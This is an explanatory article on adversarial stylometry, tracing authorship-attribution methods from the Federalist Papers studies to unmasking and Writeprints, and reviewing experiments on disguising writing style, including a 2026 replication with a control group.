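# Adversarial stylometry: the contest between authorship attribution and style obfuscation since the early 2000s

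## How writing style identifies an author, and what it takes to hide it

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and its best-known use is to work out who wrote a text. Scholars have applied it to disputed plays, letters and political essays since the end of the nineteenth century. Police and courts took it up in the 1990s, and it also works on blog posts, emails and online reviews. In adversarial stylometry, a writer who wants to stay unknown changes the style of a text, by hand or with software, to make its author harder to identify while keeping its meaning. Researchers call this obfuscation, and a program that automates it an obfuscator. The opposing program, which picks an author for a text, is called an attributor.

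### What an attributor counts

English offers many ways to say nearly the same thing, and people favor some of them without deciding to. These preferences are measurable even among people with similar backgrounds. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch students with similar schooling each wrote nine pieces on set topics. Given a piece by one of two students, a statistical method identified the right one more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

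An attributor works from a feature set, which is a list of things to count. The classic choice is function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "upon", which hold a sentence together and have little to do with its topic. Character n-grams are runs of n consecutive characters (the 3-grams of "upon" are "upo" and "pon"), and they capture spelling, word endings and punctuation. Some feature sets add sentence lengths or sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. Misspellings can be the most revealing feature. Rao and Rohatgi (2000), in *Can Pseudonymity Really Guarantee Privacy?*, could pick out three prominent members of a cryptography newsgroup by their spelling alone; one of them wrote "naiive", another "cought" and "propietary".

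A spell-checker can correct a misspelling like "naiive", but few people know how often they write "of", and fewer still could keep the number down for several pages. Stylometrists therefore like habits that writers don't notice, because these persist from one topic to the next and people rarely think to disguise them.

### The Federalist Papers

The study that established function words as evidence of authorship examined the *Federalist Papers*, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace set out to determine, by counting words, whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the twelve disputed essays. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963) summarised their work, and their book *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964) gave it in full.

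Hamilton and Madison wrote in similar styles. An earlier count had put their average sentence lengths at 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively. Topic words such as "war" didn't help tell them apart either, because their frequency depends on an essay's subject. The word "upon" did help, since Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. According to Cook (2025), in *Analyzing the Federalist Papers*, the two researchers had no electronic text, so they cut a printed copy into single words. The 1963 paper also thanks three people for programming word counts, so they can't have done all the counting by hand.

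To turn counts into evidence, Mosteller and Wallace asked how probable each count would be if Hamilton were the author, and how probable if Madison were. Suppose, in their own simplified example, that Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and that a 2,000-word essay contains it four times. If the word turns up at random at a steady rate (statisticians call this a Poisson distribution), the probability of four occurrences is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, so this word alone favours Madison by about 10 to 1. In general, a word that occurs x times in a text of w thousand words adds

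x · log(h/m) − w · (h − m)

to the logarithm of the odds for Hamilton, where h and m are the two men's rates per thousand words. The sum over all the words, treated as independent, gives the verdict.

An analysis of 30 words pointed to Madison as the author of all twelve papers. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after several corrections, and next weakest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. The formal odds for the other ten were far higher, but Mosteller and Wallace warned against taking them at face value because the model did not account for calculation errors or for one man heavily revising the other's draft. They were surprised that "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also" together provided more evidence than "upon".

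Mosteller and Wallace also found that a single word could greatly shift the odds of authorship, which matters to anyone trying to hide. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that a later book edition dropped, and they had mostly worked from the book. Restoring the word cut the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. The odds were still in the millions to one, but at that rate about seven added "upon"s in an essay of 2,100 words would have pointed to Hamilton. It would probably have taken a few more, because the more cautious of their two statistical models gives less weight to a rare word when it recurs. In 2006 two researchers deliberately made changes of this kind to the same papers.

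### A distance, and three edits that reverse it

Instead of using probabilities, many attributors take the simpler approach of treating each text as a point in space and measuring the distance between points. For example, an attributor could count three function words in a disputed 1,000-word text and in writing by two hypothetical candidates, A and B.

| | upon | but | also | Distance to A | Distance to B |
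|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (per 1,000 words) | 3 | 8 | 2 | | |
| Candidate B (per 1,000 words) | 0 | 5 | 5 | | |
| Disputed text | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Disputed text after three edits | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It is √(0² + 1² + 1²), or 1.4, between the disputed text and A, and √(3² + 2² + 2²), or 4.1, between the text and B, so the answer is A by a wide margin. If A did write the text and changes all three "upon"s to "on", the distance to A grows to √11, or 3.3, and the distance to B shrinks to √8, or 2.8. The answer is now B, although only three words in a thousand have changed and few readers would notice.

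These edits defeat one particular feature set. An attributor that also counts "on" will find three more than before, which may be enough to restore the right answer, depending on A's and B's habits. Real feature sets have hundreds of features, usually rescaled so that a very common word like "the" doesn't dominate, and a change that lowers one count tends to raise another.

### Attribution, verification and the learning machines

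Attribution means picking a text's author from a list of candidates. The list is closed if the true author is certainly on it and open if the right answer may be "none of these". Verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two texts, or one text and a set of samples, have the same author. An attribution method can do this by declaring a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Accuracy has to be compared with chance, which is one in k for k equally likely candidates. An accuracy of 30% is worse than chance with two candidates but far better than chance with a hundred.

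The figure also depends on which texts are tested. An attributor learns each candidate's habits from training texts, so a fair trial tests it on different ones. In a side study, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using half of the essays of known authorship. The resulting score separated Hamilton and Madison by 6.9 standard deviations on that half, but by only 4.5 on the other. The words they had suspected of depending on topic, in their words, "fell flat on their faces" on the second half, while "upon" still worked well.

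Two kinds of machine learning model are common in this field. One is the support vector machine, which represents each text as a point, like those in the table, with one dimension for every feature. It searches for the flat boundary that separates one author's training texts from another's with the widest possible gap on either side, then attributes a new text to the author on whose side it falls. With many candidates, it draws many boundaries and picks the author with the best overall score.

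A neural text representation replaces the list of features with a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole text. Training adjusts the network until texts by the same person get similar lists and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. An analyst again compares two texts by measuring the distance between them, but no human chose the dimensions, and it is hard to say which habit any of them reflects. Someone trying to hide therefore can't look up a telltale word such as "upon" and remove it. Wang cites a network of this kind that learned to tell apart the reviews of 64,248 Amazon users with the content words blanked out. It scored about 0.79 at verification on a scale where 1 is perfect.

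### Pseudonyms that style can link

Stylometry became a privacy concern only late in its history, when two IBM researchers, Rao and Rohatgi, pointed out that the privacy tools of the time hid a user's name and network address but left the message almost unchanged. They collected 53,914 posts written between 1992 and 1997 on the newsgroup sci.crypt and removed headers, signatures and quoted text. They split the writing of 68 prolific posters into an earlier and a later set, as if each person had used two pseudonyms. The task was to match each person's two sets, with the undivided posts of another 49 people included as decoys.

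The method began by measuring how often each function word appeared under each pseudonym. These rates are correlated, so Rao and Rohatgi used principal component analysis to replace them with uncorrelated combinations, ordered by how much the authors differ on each. They kept about 50 of these combinations and judged two pseudonyms to be the same person when each was the other's nearest neighbour. With at least 5,000 words per pseudonym, the method found 40 of the 68 pairs and made two false matches. With at least 10,000 words, it found 34 of 42 and made one false match. Around 6,500 words worked nearly as well as 10,000.

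These conditions favored attribution, because the posters wrote both halves in the same forum and voice and weren't trying to disguise their style. When Rao and Rohatgi compared seven people's newsgroup posts with their messages to a mailing list, the correct match was the nearest in five cases, but the posts matched poorly with the same people's formal technical standards. Differences in genre can obscure an author's style, so Wang lists comparable genre among the conditions for a sound attribution, along with several thousand words from each candidate and, usually, several hundred in the disputed text. Attribution can still work with a large number of candidates. In a 2012 experiment that Wang cites, the correct author was identified from among 100,000 bloggers more than 20% of the time, compared with a one in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly.

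### Who hides and who looks

Whistleblowers are the standard example of people with good reason to hide their identity, and employers are well placed to identify them because they hold years of staff memos and emails. Wang examines a case in which an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their companies, attacked the game company Machine Zone. The company sued the reviewer and sought a court order for the reviewer's identity, but an appeals court sided with Glassdoor. Machine Zone never tried stylometry, so Wang simulated it with 17 other writers, using about 6,500 words from each and a support vector machine trained on function words. The classifier ranked the true author of a withheld sample first, with a probability of 0.18 against a chance level of 0.06. After Wang used translation software to translate the sample into German and back, the true author dropped to third.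 This test of a single text is only an illustration, and a reviewer ranked third of seventeen would still be on a short list of people an employer could question.

Activists and journalists' sources have similar reasons to hide. So do people who write fake reviews, run several accounts in a criminal forum, or harass someone under a false name, and any method that protects activists and sources protects them too. The people who try to identify authors are just as varied. The Unabomber, who attacked people involved in modern technology, was caught after his brother recognised the style of his manifesto. In 2013 analysts compared the common words and character 4-grams of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith, with the work of J. K. Rowling, who then confirmed that she had written it.

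### Four ways to hide, and three tests

The oldest way to hide a writing style is to write differently on purpose, for example with shorter sentences or plainer words. A writer can also imitate somebody else, which gives the attributor evidence for the wrong person and may get an innocent person into trouble. Round-trip translation, as in Wang's example, leaves the rewording to a translation program. Rao and Rohatgi suggested it in 2000 but called the idea "somewhat facetious", because the translation programs of the time would have ruined the meaning. In automatic rewriting, an obfuscator swaps words or recasts whole sentences, often using its own attributor to check whether the disguise is working yet.

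Obfuscated text is usually judged by criteria from PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics that set obfuscation as a task from 2016 to 2018. PAN's task description, *Author Masking*, requires the text to be safe, sound and sensible. Safe means that forensic analysis does not reveal the author, sound means that the text's meaning follows from the original's, and sensible means that the text is inconspicuous to a reader. An untouched text is sound and sensible, and a page of random words is safe, but every edit made for safety puts the other two properties at risk. A whistleblower may not care if the prose looks processed, as long as nobody can tell who wrote it, but a forger's text must not look processed.

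### What each side knows, and who moves last

Safety is also the property a writer can never fully check, because it depends on an opponent the writer hasn't met. Security researchers therefore use a threat model, a statement of what each side knows and can do. In the easiest case for the writer, the opponent's attributor is available, and the writer can keep editing until it gives the wrong name. More often the writer knows only the type of attributor or only the candidates' training texts, and sometimes neither. The best plan is then to build a substitute attributor, edit the text until it fools the substitute, and hope the same edits fool the real one. Researchers call this carryover transferability. The three edits in the table would transfer to any attributor that relies on "upon", but might fail against one that also counts "on".

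Attributors also vary in what they know. An attributor may be unaware that the text is disguised, may suspect it, or may know which obfuscator the writer used. In the last case, it can run that program on its own training texts to learn what each candidate's writing looks like in disguise. An attributor trained or designed with obfuscation in mind is called adaptive. Predictable disguises are the most vulnerable to this kind of attributor. According to Wang, researchers who knew the method could partly undo obfuscations that involved little randomness.

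The order in which the writer and the attributor act matters as much as what they know. An experiment that fixes the attribution method first and then lets the writer edit against it tends to make hiding look easier than it is, because the writer moves last. Outside the laboratory, the writer usually moves first, and anyone can keep a copy of a public text and analyze it later with a better method. The oldest posts in Rao and Rohatgi's collection dated from January 1992, and their authors could no longer change them by the time the analysis appeared in 2000.

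## Changing the Federalist Papers word by word (2006)

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, worked out how many changes like the extra "upon" in No. 58 it would take to reverse Mosteller and Wallace's attribution of all twelve disputed *Federalist* essays. The pair worked at Microsoft Research and had in mind a tool that would tell a whistleblower which words to use more and which to use less. The *Federalist Papers* suited them because other researchers had already published several ways of attributing the essays, so they didn't have to devise their own methods to test against. They accepted that Madison wrote the disputed essays and pretended he wanted to hide it.

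This imaginary Madison has several advantages. He knows that the only other candidate is Hamilton, he has 51 of Hamilton's essays and 14 of his own to study, and the attribution methods don't adapt to his edits.

### Choosing the words

To hide his authorship, Madison would need to know which words identify him and how much to change the frequency of each. Kacmarcik and Gamon got both from decision trees, which sort documents with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "upon" makes up more than 0.31% of the words. The first question is the one that best separates the two authors. They built a tree from the 65 essays of known authorship, noted the word and cut-off in its first question, deleted that word from the data and built another tree. They repeated this until the trees did no better than always answering "Hamilton", which is right for 78% of those essays. This gave them a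 ranking of 2,477 of the 8,674 distinct words and punctuation marks in the collection.

"Upon" ranked first among the words that separate Hamilton from Madison, and "whilst" ranked second. Hamilton wrote "while" 36 times and "whilst" once, whereas Madison wrote "whilst" 12 times and never "while". But when Kacmarcik and Gamon moved the frequencies of the top ten words past their cut-offs, their test attributor still assigned half of the disputed essays to Madison, probably because many of the ten are rare. "Whilst", "consequently" and "wished" appear once each in No. 49, so correcting them barely alters the counts. The most common words were no use by themselves either. "The" separates the two men so poorly that it never entered the ranking and therefore had no cut-off to aim for.

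The successful approach ranked only words that occurred more than once per thousand words in either man's writing. That left 35, and changing the frequencies of the top 14 was enough to shift the attribution of all twelve essays to Hamilton. In No. 49, Madison would have to make 42 changes, 29 of them insertions. He would add seven uses of "to", six each of "upon" and "in", four of "those", three of "there", two of "any" and one of "men", and remove nine of "on", two of "by" and one each of "less" and "and". "Powers", "at" and the semicolon needed no change.

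The method moves each word's rate only just past its cut-off. Kacmarcik and Gamon wanted the text to stop resembling Madison's, not to pass as somebody else's, and they warned that a text with strong markers of several writers might look tampered with. With only two candidates, however, ruling out one always points to the other.

### Five attributors

The study tested its edits against five support vector machines that differed only in the words they counted. Two used Mosteller and Wallace's lists, of 70 and 30 words, and the others used lists of 11, 8 and 3 words from 1990s studies. Before editing, the model using the 30-word list attributed every disputed essay except No. 55 to Madison. After editing, all five models attributed all twelve disputed essays to Hamilton.

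| Words counted | Average fall in confidence that Madison is the author |
|---|---|
| 70 | 74.7% |
| 30 | 84.4% |
| 11 | 82.7% |
| 8 | 93.5% |
| 3 | 99.0% |

The average of the five is 86.9%. The "more than 83%" in the paper's abstract leaves out the three-word attributor, which counted only "upon", "our" and "are" and so had little other evidence to use once "upon" had changed. These are falls in the classifier's confidence, not its accuracy, so a fall of 83% takes a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.15.

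Kacmarcik and Gamon drew their 14 words from the whole vocabulary rather than from the word lists of the attributors they tested against, so this was also a small test of transferability. But the five attributors were similar. All were the same kind of classifier, trained on the same essays, and counted single words, and all three of the short lists include "upon". Kacmarcik and Gamon had also already used the 30-word attributor to compare their ways of choosing words, so it wasn't a new test.

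Kacmarcik and Gamon reported an average of 14.2 changes per 1,000 words, which they thought a motivated person could manage. Their count of changes looks right, but their word counts seem to be roughly double the true ones, perhaps because the software also counted the spaces between words. They list No. 58 at 4,398 words, where Mosteller and Wallace had about 2,100. They list No. 49 at 3,849 words, but six uses of "upon" in an essay of that length would be a rate of 1.6 per thousand, only half the 3.1 that their own cut-off requires. If the word counts are doubled, the true figure was nearer 30 changes per 1,000 words, or roughly one per sentence, since Hamilton and Madison averaged about 35 words to a sentence. That is still feasible for someone with a strong reason to hide, but it is much more than light editing.

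### Edited counts, unedited essays

Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the numbers given to the classifiers, not the text of No. 49 or the other essays. This let them study each word separately and kept their own writing habits out of prose that should have been Madison's.

In a real essay, word counts don't change independently. Replacing "on" with "upon" moves two counts in the right direction, and six such swaps would make 12 of the 42 changes in No. 49. But adding seven "to"s also means adding verbs or nouns, and these bring in words that another attributor may be counting. Kacmarcik and Gamon acknowledged that insertions are harder than deletions. A writer can search a text for "on" but has to invent a place for another "those", and more than two thirds of the changes in No. 49 were insertions.

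So the experiment tested only safety, one of the three properties that PAN later asked for, and did so on texts that were never written. It left open whether Madison could have made these changes in readable English without weakening his argument. Wang likewise considers the method's effect on actual writing unclear. The experiment did establish that a modest shift in a few word counts is enough to reverse the attributions, and that the attributor using the fewest words was the easiest to fool.

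### Unmasking

Kacmarcik and Gamon then tested their own disguise against a stronger method. *Authorship Verification as a One-Class Classification Problem* (Koppel and Schler, 2004) had introduced it as a verification method for long texts, and *Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007) described it in more detail under the name "unmasking".

An obvious way to verify authorship is to train a classifier to tell the two texts apart and to conclude, if it succeeds, that they have different authors. This works badly. Koppel and colleagues could distinguish *The House of the Seven Gables* from the work of Herman Melville and James Fenimore Cooper with more than 98% accuracy, but they could distinguish it just as well from the work of Nathaniel Hawthorne, who wrote it. A handful of words did all the work. "She" is more common in *Gables*, for instance, and "he" in Hawthorne's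 *The Scarlet Letter*. Two books by one person often differ consistently in a few words like these, because the subject has changed, the author has aged or the author is trying to hide. Unmasking therefore asks how much difference is left without those words:

1. Cut both texts into chunks of at least 500 words and count the 250 words that are most common across the two.
2. Train a support vector machine on nine tenths of the chunks to tell which text a chunk comes from, and test it on the remaining tenth. Rotate until every tenth has served as the test, and record the average accuracy.
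3. Delete the three words that point most strongly to one text and the three that point most strongly to the other.
4. Go back to step 2, and after several rounds plot how the accuracy has fallen.

If one person wrote both texts, the accuracy should drop suddenly, because few differences remain once the obvious ones are removed. If two people wrote them, it should decline slowly, because their habits differ in many words. A second classifier, trained on accuracy curves from books of known authorship, then classifies each new curve as same-author or different-author. In a trial on 21 books by ten authors, this procedure correctly identified 19 of 20 same-author pairs and 181 of 189 different-author pairs. Its errors included attributing Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to each of her sisters.

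Unmasking is hard to evade by changing only a few words. Suppose Madison has changed how often he uses 14 words. A classifier can now easily separate the disguised essays from his others, mainly by those 14 words. But step 3 deletes the words that best separate the two sets, six at a time, so the more he has changed his use of "upon" and "on", the sooner they are deleted. After about three rounds most of the disguise is gone, and more than 200 words remain that Madison still uses at his usual rates.

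Koppel and colleagues had one real case that may have involved a disguise. Ben Ish Chai, the leading rabbinic scholar of Baghdad in the late nineteenth century, published a collection of 524 legal letters that he claimed to have found in an archive. Historians believe he wrote them himself, and there is some evidence that he altered his style. His standard sign-off phrases most clearly separated these letters from 509 that he acknowledged, and unmasking removed those phrases at the start. The accuracy then fell much further than it did for four other rabbis of the same region and period. Nobody knows whether he changed his sign-off to deceive or because he came to prefer another one.

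### Shallow and deep anonymization

When Kacmarcik and Gamon applied unmasking to the altered counts, Madison was still recognisable. A classifier's accuracy in telling the disguised essays from his known ones fell in the way typical of a single author. However, it stayed higher than it had for the unedited essays, so changing the 14 words had given some protection.

Kacmarcik and Gamon therefore distinguished two levels of anonymization. Shallow anonymization changes a few features and defeats only standard attributors. Deep anonymization, which comes in degrees, also has to hold up after an analyst removes the most obvious differences. To measure it, they compared how easily a classifier could separate the disguised essays from Hamilton's and from Madison's own over successive rounds of this removal. A large gap between the two results means that the essays are still much closer to Madison's.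 If the gap vanished, they would be no closer to Madison's than to Hamilton's, and unmasking could not tell which of them wrote the essays.

To counter unmasking, they continued down the list. Changing all 35 words instead of 14 narrowed the gap further and, by their count, raised the number of changes from 14.2 to 25.1 per 1,000 words, or about 77% more editing. With the essay lengths corrected, it would be around 50 per 1,000, or one word in twenty. They named no point at which Madison would be safe. A writer was meant to watch the gap shrink and decide when to stop, moving on to rarer words if 35 weren't enough.

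A single short paper thus contains a disguise, an attack that defeats it and a deeper disguise to counter that attack. The paper didn't go on to improve the attack, which was already a weakened version. With only 14 known essays and 12 disputed ones to train on, Kacmarcik and Gamon found that larger word lists gave unstable results, so they counted the 50 most common words instead of 250. Changing 35 words is a much more thorough disguise when the attributor counts 50 words than when it counts 250. More words don't always help the attributor, though. When Koppel and colleagues started from 1,000 words and kept their other settings, they recognised only 11 of the 20 same-author pairs, because ten rounds of deletions no longer reduced the list to the small set of words on which the method depends.

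Unmasking is also less effective on short texts, which this test did not show. The method requires enough text to cut into many chunks, and Kacmarcik and Gamon ran it on all twelve disputed essays together. A single 2,000-word essay would yield at most four chunks, too few to train a classifier on. Unmasking is therefore much less of a threat to a whistleblower with a single memo to hide than to a novelist or a prolific blogger.

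In *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation* (2019), Bevendorff, Potthast and colleagues used software to rewrite real texts. Changing about 3% of each text cut the share of same-author pairs that unmasking identified from 63% to 42%, but the researchers considered about half of the changes they reviewed nonsensical.

*Secure Obfuscation of Authoring Style* (Le, Safavi-Naini and Galib, 2015) describes an attack on the 2006 method. The method is deterministic, so anyone with the same training essays can rebuild its list of words and cut-offs. Because it pushes every word on the list away from the true author's habits, Le and colleagues proposed identifying the true author as the candidate farthest from the disguised text on all of them. They based this on the algorithm and didn't test it on the essays. Their argument also assumes that the writer moves each word close to the rate of the most distant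 candidate, whereas Kacmarcik and Gamon stop just past the cut-off. But stopping there also leaves a trace, since hardly any undisguised essay would have so many words just past their cut-offs.

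## Volunteers who disguised their own writing (2009 to 2012), and the 2026 replication

Kacmarcik and Gamon edited only the word counts of their imaginary Madison, without writing any new sentences. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009), Brennan and Greenstadt, two computer scientists at Drexel University in Philadelphia, asked real people to disguise their own writing and let them decide what to change.

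Fifteen volunteers each submitted about 5,000 words of formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighborhood to a friend who had never been there and tried to hide who they were, without being told how. In the second, they narrated their day in the third person, imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. Brennan and Greenstadt put the hiding task first because they feared that the volunteers would otherwise imitate McCarthy in both pieces. The volunteers knew nothing about stylometry and spent 30 to 40 minutes on their disguises.

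Brennan and Greenstadt tested three attribution methods on groups of two to five writers. The first was Signature, a free program that compares word lengths, letters and punctuation. The second was a neural network that used nine measurements, including sentence length, syllables per word and readability scores. The third gave a candidate points for each word their writing shared with the disputed text, and more points if the word had many synonyms, on the theory that a writer who uses "verdant" has chosen it over many alternatives. On ordinary writing, the three methods had average accuracies of 95%, 78.5% and about 92%, respectively.

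The attribution methods did about as well as guessing on essays written to hide the author's style. They did worse on the imitations of McCarthy, attributing them to the true author less than 5% of the time on average and to McCarthy 68% to 91% of the time, depending on the method. These percentages come from very few essays. The best result on the essays written to hide a style was 62.5%, in four groups of two, which is five of eight essays correct, compared with an average of four from guessing.

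### A thousand more attributors

The first three attributors may have been poor choices, so Juola and Vescovi (2011), in *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*, tried 1,080 on the essays of the twelve volunteers who had agreed to publication. Each attributor combined a way of cleaning up the text, a kind of feature and a statistical method. On the essays in which volunteers hid their style, average accuracy was 9.9%, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and no method was significantly better than chance. The best combinations got five of the twelve right. Guessing would do that well about once in 500 tries, so about two of the 1,080 should do so by luck.

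The kind of feature seemed to matter more than the statistical method. Attributors that counted character 3-grams averaged 21%, while those that counted whole words averaged 8%, and 26 of the 28 best combinations used character 3-grams. Juola and Vescovi thought this made sense because a writer can easily choose different words but can hardly control how often each letter occurs. They contrasted an editor's request for American spelling with a request to "use no more than 10% e's".

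The advantage disappeared on the imitations. The 1,080 attributors averaged 4% accuracy on them, about half of what guessing would give, and attributed them to McCarthy 48% of the time. One of the nine statistical methods inflates the 48%, because it attributed every imitation to McCarthy, whatever features it used. Without that method, the average is about 41%, still far above the 8% expected from guessing.

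### Writeprints

The 2009 tests left out what was probably the strongest attributor available, Writeprints, which Ahmed Abbasi and Hsinchun Chen had published in 2008. It had reached accuracies above 90% with 50 candidates. Writeprints builds a separate feature set for each candidate, whereas most attributors use one for everybody. If one candidate never uses a feature that another does, the method treats that absence as evidence and pushes the two further apart. Its full feature set contains tens of thousands of items because it includes features found in the texts at hand, such as common misspellings and pairs of letters.

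The original Writeprints method takes a lot of computing. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) wanted to run thousands of tests, so in *Adversarial Stylometry* they replaced the method with a support vector machine and a fixed list of 557 features, called Writeprints-Static. The replacement did about as well as the original on the texts from their earlier volunteers.

| Features in Writeprints-Static | Number |
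|---|---|
| Function words | 403 |
| Common character 2-grams | 39 |
| Single letters | 26 |
| Parts of speech | 22 |
| Special characters | 21 |
| Common character 3-grams | 20 |
| Digits | 10 |
| Punctuation | 8 |
| Totals and averages, such as word length | 6 |
| Vocabulary richness (words used only once or twice) | 2 |

Nobody can track 403 function words while writing. The attributors that Kacmarcik and Gamon defeated counted at most 70 words, so one that counted 403 was much harder to evade. The fixed list, however, omits misspellings, which had been enough to expose three members of Rao and Rohatgi's newsgroup.

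### Forty-five paid writers

For the larger experiment, Brennan and colleagues recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They offered three dollars, plus two for careful work, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that met their requirements. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of scholarly prose and then did the same two tasks as the earlier volunteers, except that the description of the neighborhood was now framed as part of a college application. The work took about an hour.

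The researchers first measured how well the attributors worked on undisguised writing. They cut the scholarly prose into passages of about 500 words and trained and tested on them in rotation, as in unmasking, for 1,000 random groups of writers at each size from 5 to 40. With 40 candidates, the support vector machine with Writeprints-Static was right about 82% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The researchers then trained the attributors on all of the scholarly prose and tested them on the disguised essays.

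On the essays written to hide the author's style, accuracy fell to chance for the neural network and the synonym method, and to somewhat above chance for the support vector machine. On the imitations, even the support vector machine fell below chance. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, though the support vector machine did so only about half as often as the other two. Brennan and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on stylometry in a sensitive case unless there is next to no chance that the author changed their style.

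Success varied from person to person, and some disguises were poor. Some writers had such an ordinary style that attribution methods repeatedly credited them with other people's disguised essays. An employer looking for a leaker could wrongly accuse such a person.

Many of the earlier volunteers said they had hidden by "dumbing down" their prose, and measurements of the new essays fit that account. In both tasks, writers used shorter sentences and shorter words than in their scholarly samples. But people probably use shorter words to describe their street than to write a term paper, even when they aren't disguising their style. The researchers noticed this problem in one place, where they attributed the extra personal pronouns in the imitations to the instruction to write in the third person. The same problem applies to the drop in accuracy, and it is impossible to tell from the experiment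 how much of that drop came from the disguise.

### Translation there and back

Brennan and colleagues also tested round-trip translation. They used Google's and Microsoft's translators to put passages by the earlier volunteers into German or Japanese and back, or through both languages in turn. With Google and Japanese, the accuracy of a support vector machine using the nine simple measurements fell from 65% to 46%. The synonym method's accuracy did not fall (84.5% before, 84.8% after), and translation through both languages lowered it only to 75%.

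The translations were also bad. *The Road* contains the line "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever", which, after translation through German and Japanese and back into English, began "You are dead, that there always is set". Simple sentences kept their meaning, but often changed too little to disguise the writing. "They passed through the city at noon of the day following" became "They crossed the city at noon the next day". The researchers judged that translation was not a practical defence.

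### Running the experiment again with a control group

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026), Wang, Juola and Riddell checked the 2012 results in two ways. Wang also wrote the 2023 survey of the field, and Juola had worked on the 1,080 attributors.

The 2026 replication began with the original essays. Some of the original lists of letter combinations and word classes were lost, so the researchers rebuilt Writeprints-Static with 552 features instead of 557. They also had to search for suitable settings for the support vector machine because the 2012 paper didn't give any. With 40 candidate authors, they got 82.1% accuracy on undisguised passages, practically the same as before. The results on disguised essays also showed that the original calculations were sound, since accuracy again fell steeply and imitation was again more effective than obfuscation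 against the support vector machine.

In the 2012 study, nobody wrote an undisguised essay about their neighborhood, and each kind of disguise had its own topic. Wang and colleagues therefore recruited new writers on Mechanical Turk, collected about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing from each, and asked them all to describe their neighborhood for a college application. They randomly assigned each writer to hide their style, imitate McCarthy, or write normally. This produced 27 obfuscated essays, 17 imitations and 21 control essays. They then put the control essays through Google Translate to test round-trip translation.

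The table gives the accuracy of the support vector machine with the rebuilt Writeprints-Static features. It has no imitation figure for 20 candidates because only 17 people wrote imitations.

| Candidates | Chance | Control | Obfuscation | Imitation | Via Japanese | Via German | Via both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 48.9% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 36.6% | 14.0% | 21.5% | 23.6% | 26.5% | 28.9% |
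| 15 | 6.7% | 32.3% | 7.4% | 19.4% | 20.8% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 30.2% | 4.3% | – | 19.6% | 22.6% | 23.6% |

Every disguise lowered accuracy, and obfuscation reduced it to about chance. An attributor based on 512 function words produced similar results, as did RoBERTa, a neural language model that the researchers adapted to the task, although they ran RoBERTa only ten times at each group size.

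### Why the control group matters

The most surprising results are for the people who weren't disguising their writing. With 20 candidates, the attributor identified the right author only 30% of the time, although the same kind of attributor had earlier been right more than 80% of the time with 40 candidates.

The older figure came from an easier test. A typical writer in the Drexel studies had submitted about five documents, which the researchers cut into passages, so the training set usually included other passages from the same document as the test passage. This helps even an attribution method that ignores topic words. A history paper full of dates contains many digits, for instance, and a paper that keeps naming the same chemical repeats the same letter combinations. These cues don't help with a new essay about a neighborhood. Such an essay also differs in genre, and perhaps even in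 how it was typed, since people write differently in a browser's text box than in a word processor.

Brennan and colleagues compared disguised essays on a new topic with undisguised passages on old topics and credited the disguise with the whole difference. This may have exaggerated its effect, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. In the original data, baseline accuracy was 82% with 40 candidates, so it must have been at least 82% with 20. If the two groups of writers are comparable, switching to a neighborhood essay lowers accuracy by more than 50 percentage points before anyone tries to hide. Deliberate obfuscation lowers it by another 26 points.

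The missing control group made the defence look stronger than it was, and the same baseline exaggerated the threat. Brennan and colleagues had imagined an employer who collects 6,500 words from each of 100 employees to identify the author of an angry open letter with more than 90% probability. For the control group, the attributor had only 20 candidates to choose from and a similar amount of training text, and it was wrong about 70% of the time. An open letter probably differs from office reports about as much as a college application differs from a term paper.

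The higher figure may still be about right when the anonymous text resembles the known ones. Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former spokesman for WikiLeaks, heard a talk on adversarial stylometry in 2009. He later wrote that a stylometry program would have revealed that the same two people were behind all of the organization's press releases, summaries and correspondence, at a time when it claimed far more volunteers. The press releases were all in the same genre, and there were plenty of them.

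Even 30% is six times the chance level, so a whistleblower would be right to worry about it. With ten candidates, an employer who punished whoever the attributor picked would punish one of the nine who didn't write the text 63% of the time if the writer made no effort to hide, and 86% of the time if the writer obfuscated.

### How much 65 writers can show

Wang and colleagues report that all of these differences are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. I would not rely on those p-values, because the tests appear to treat the 1,000 random groups of candidates as independent observations even though the groups overlap heavily.

 

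The 21 control writers can form only 21 different groups of 20, each leaving out one person. Drawing 1,000 groups therefore mostly repeats the same results and makes the figures look far more certain than they are.

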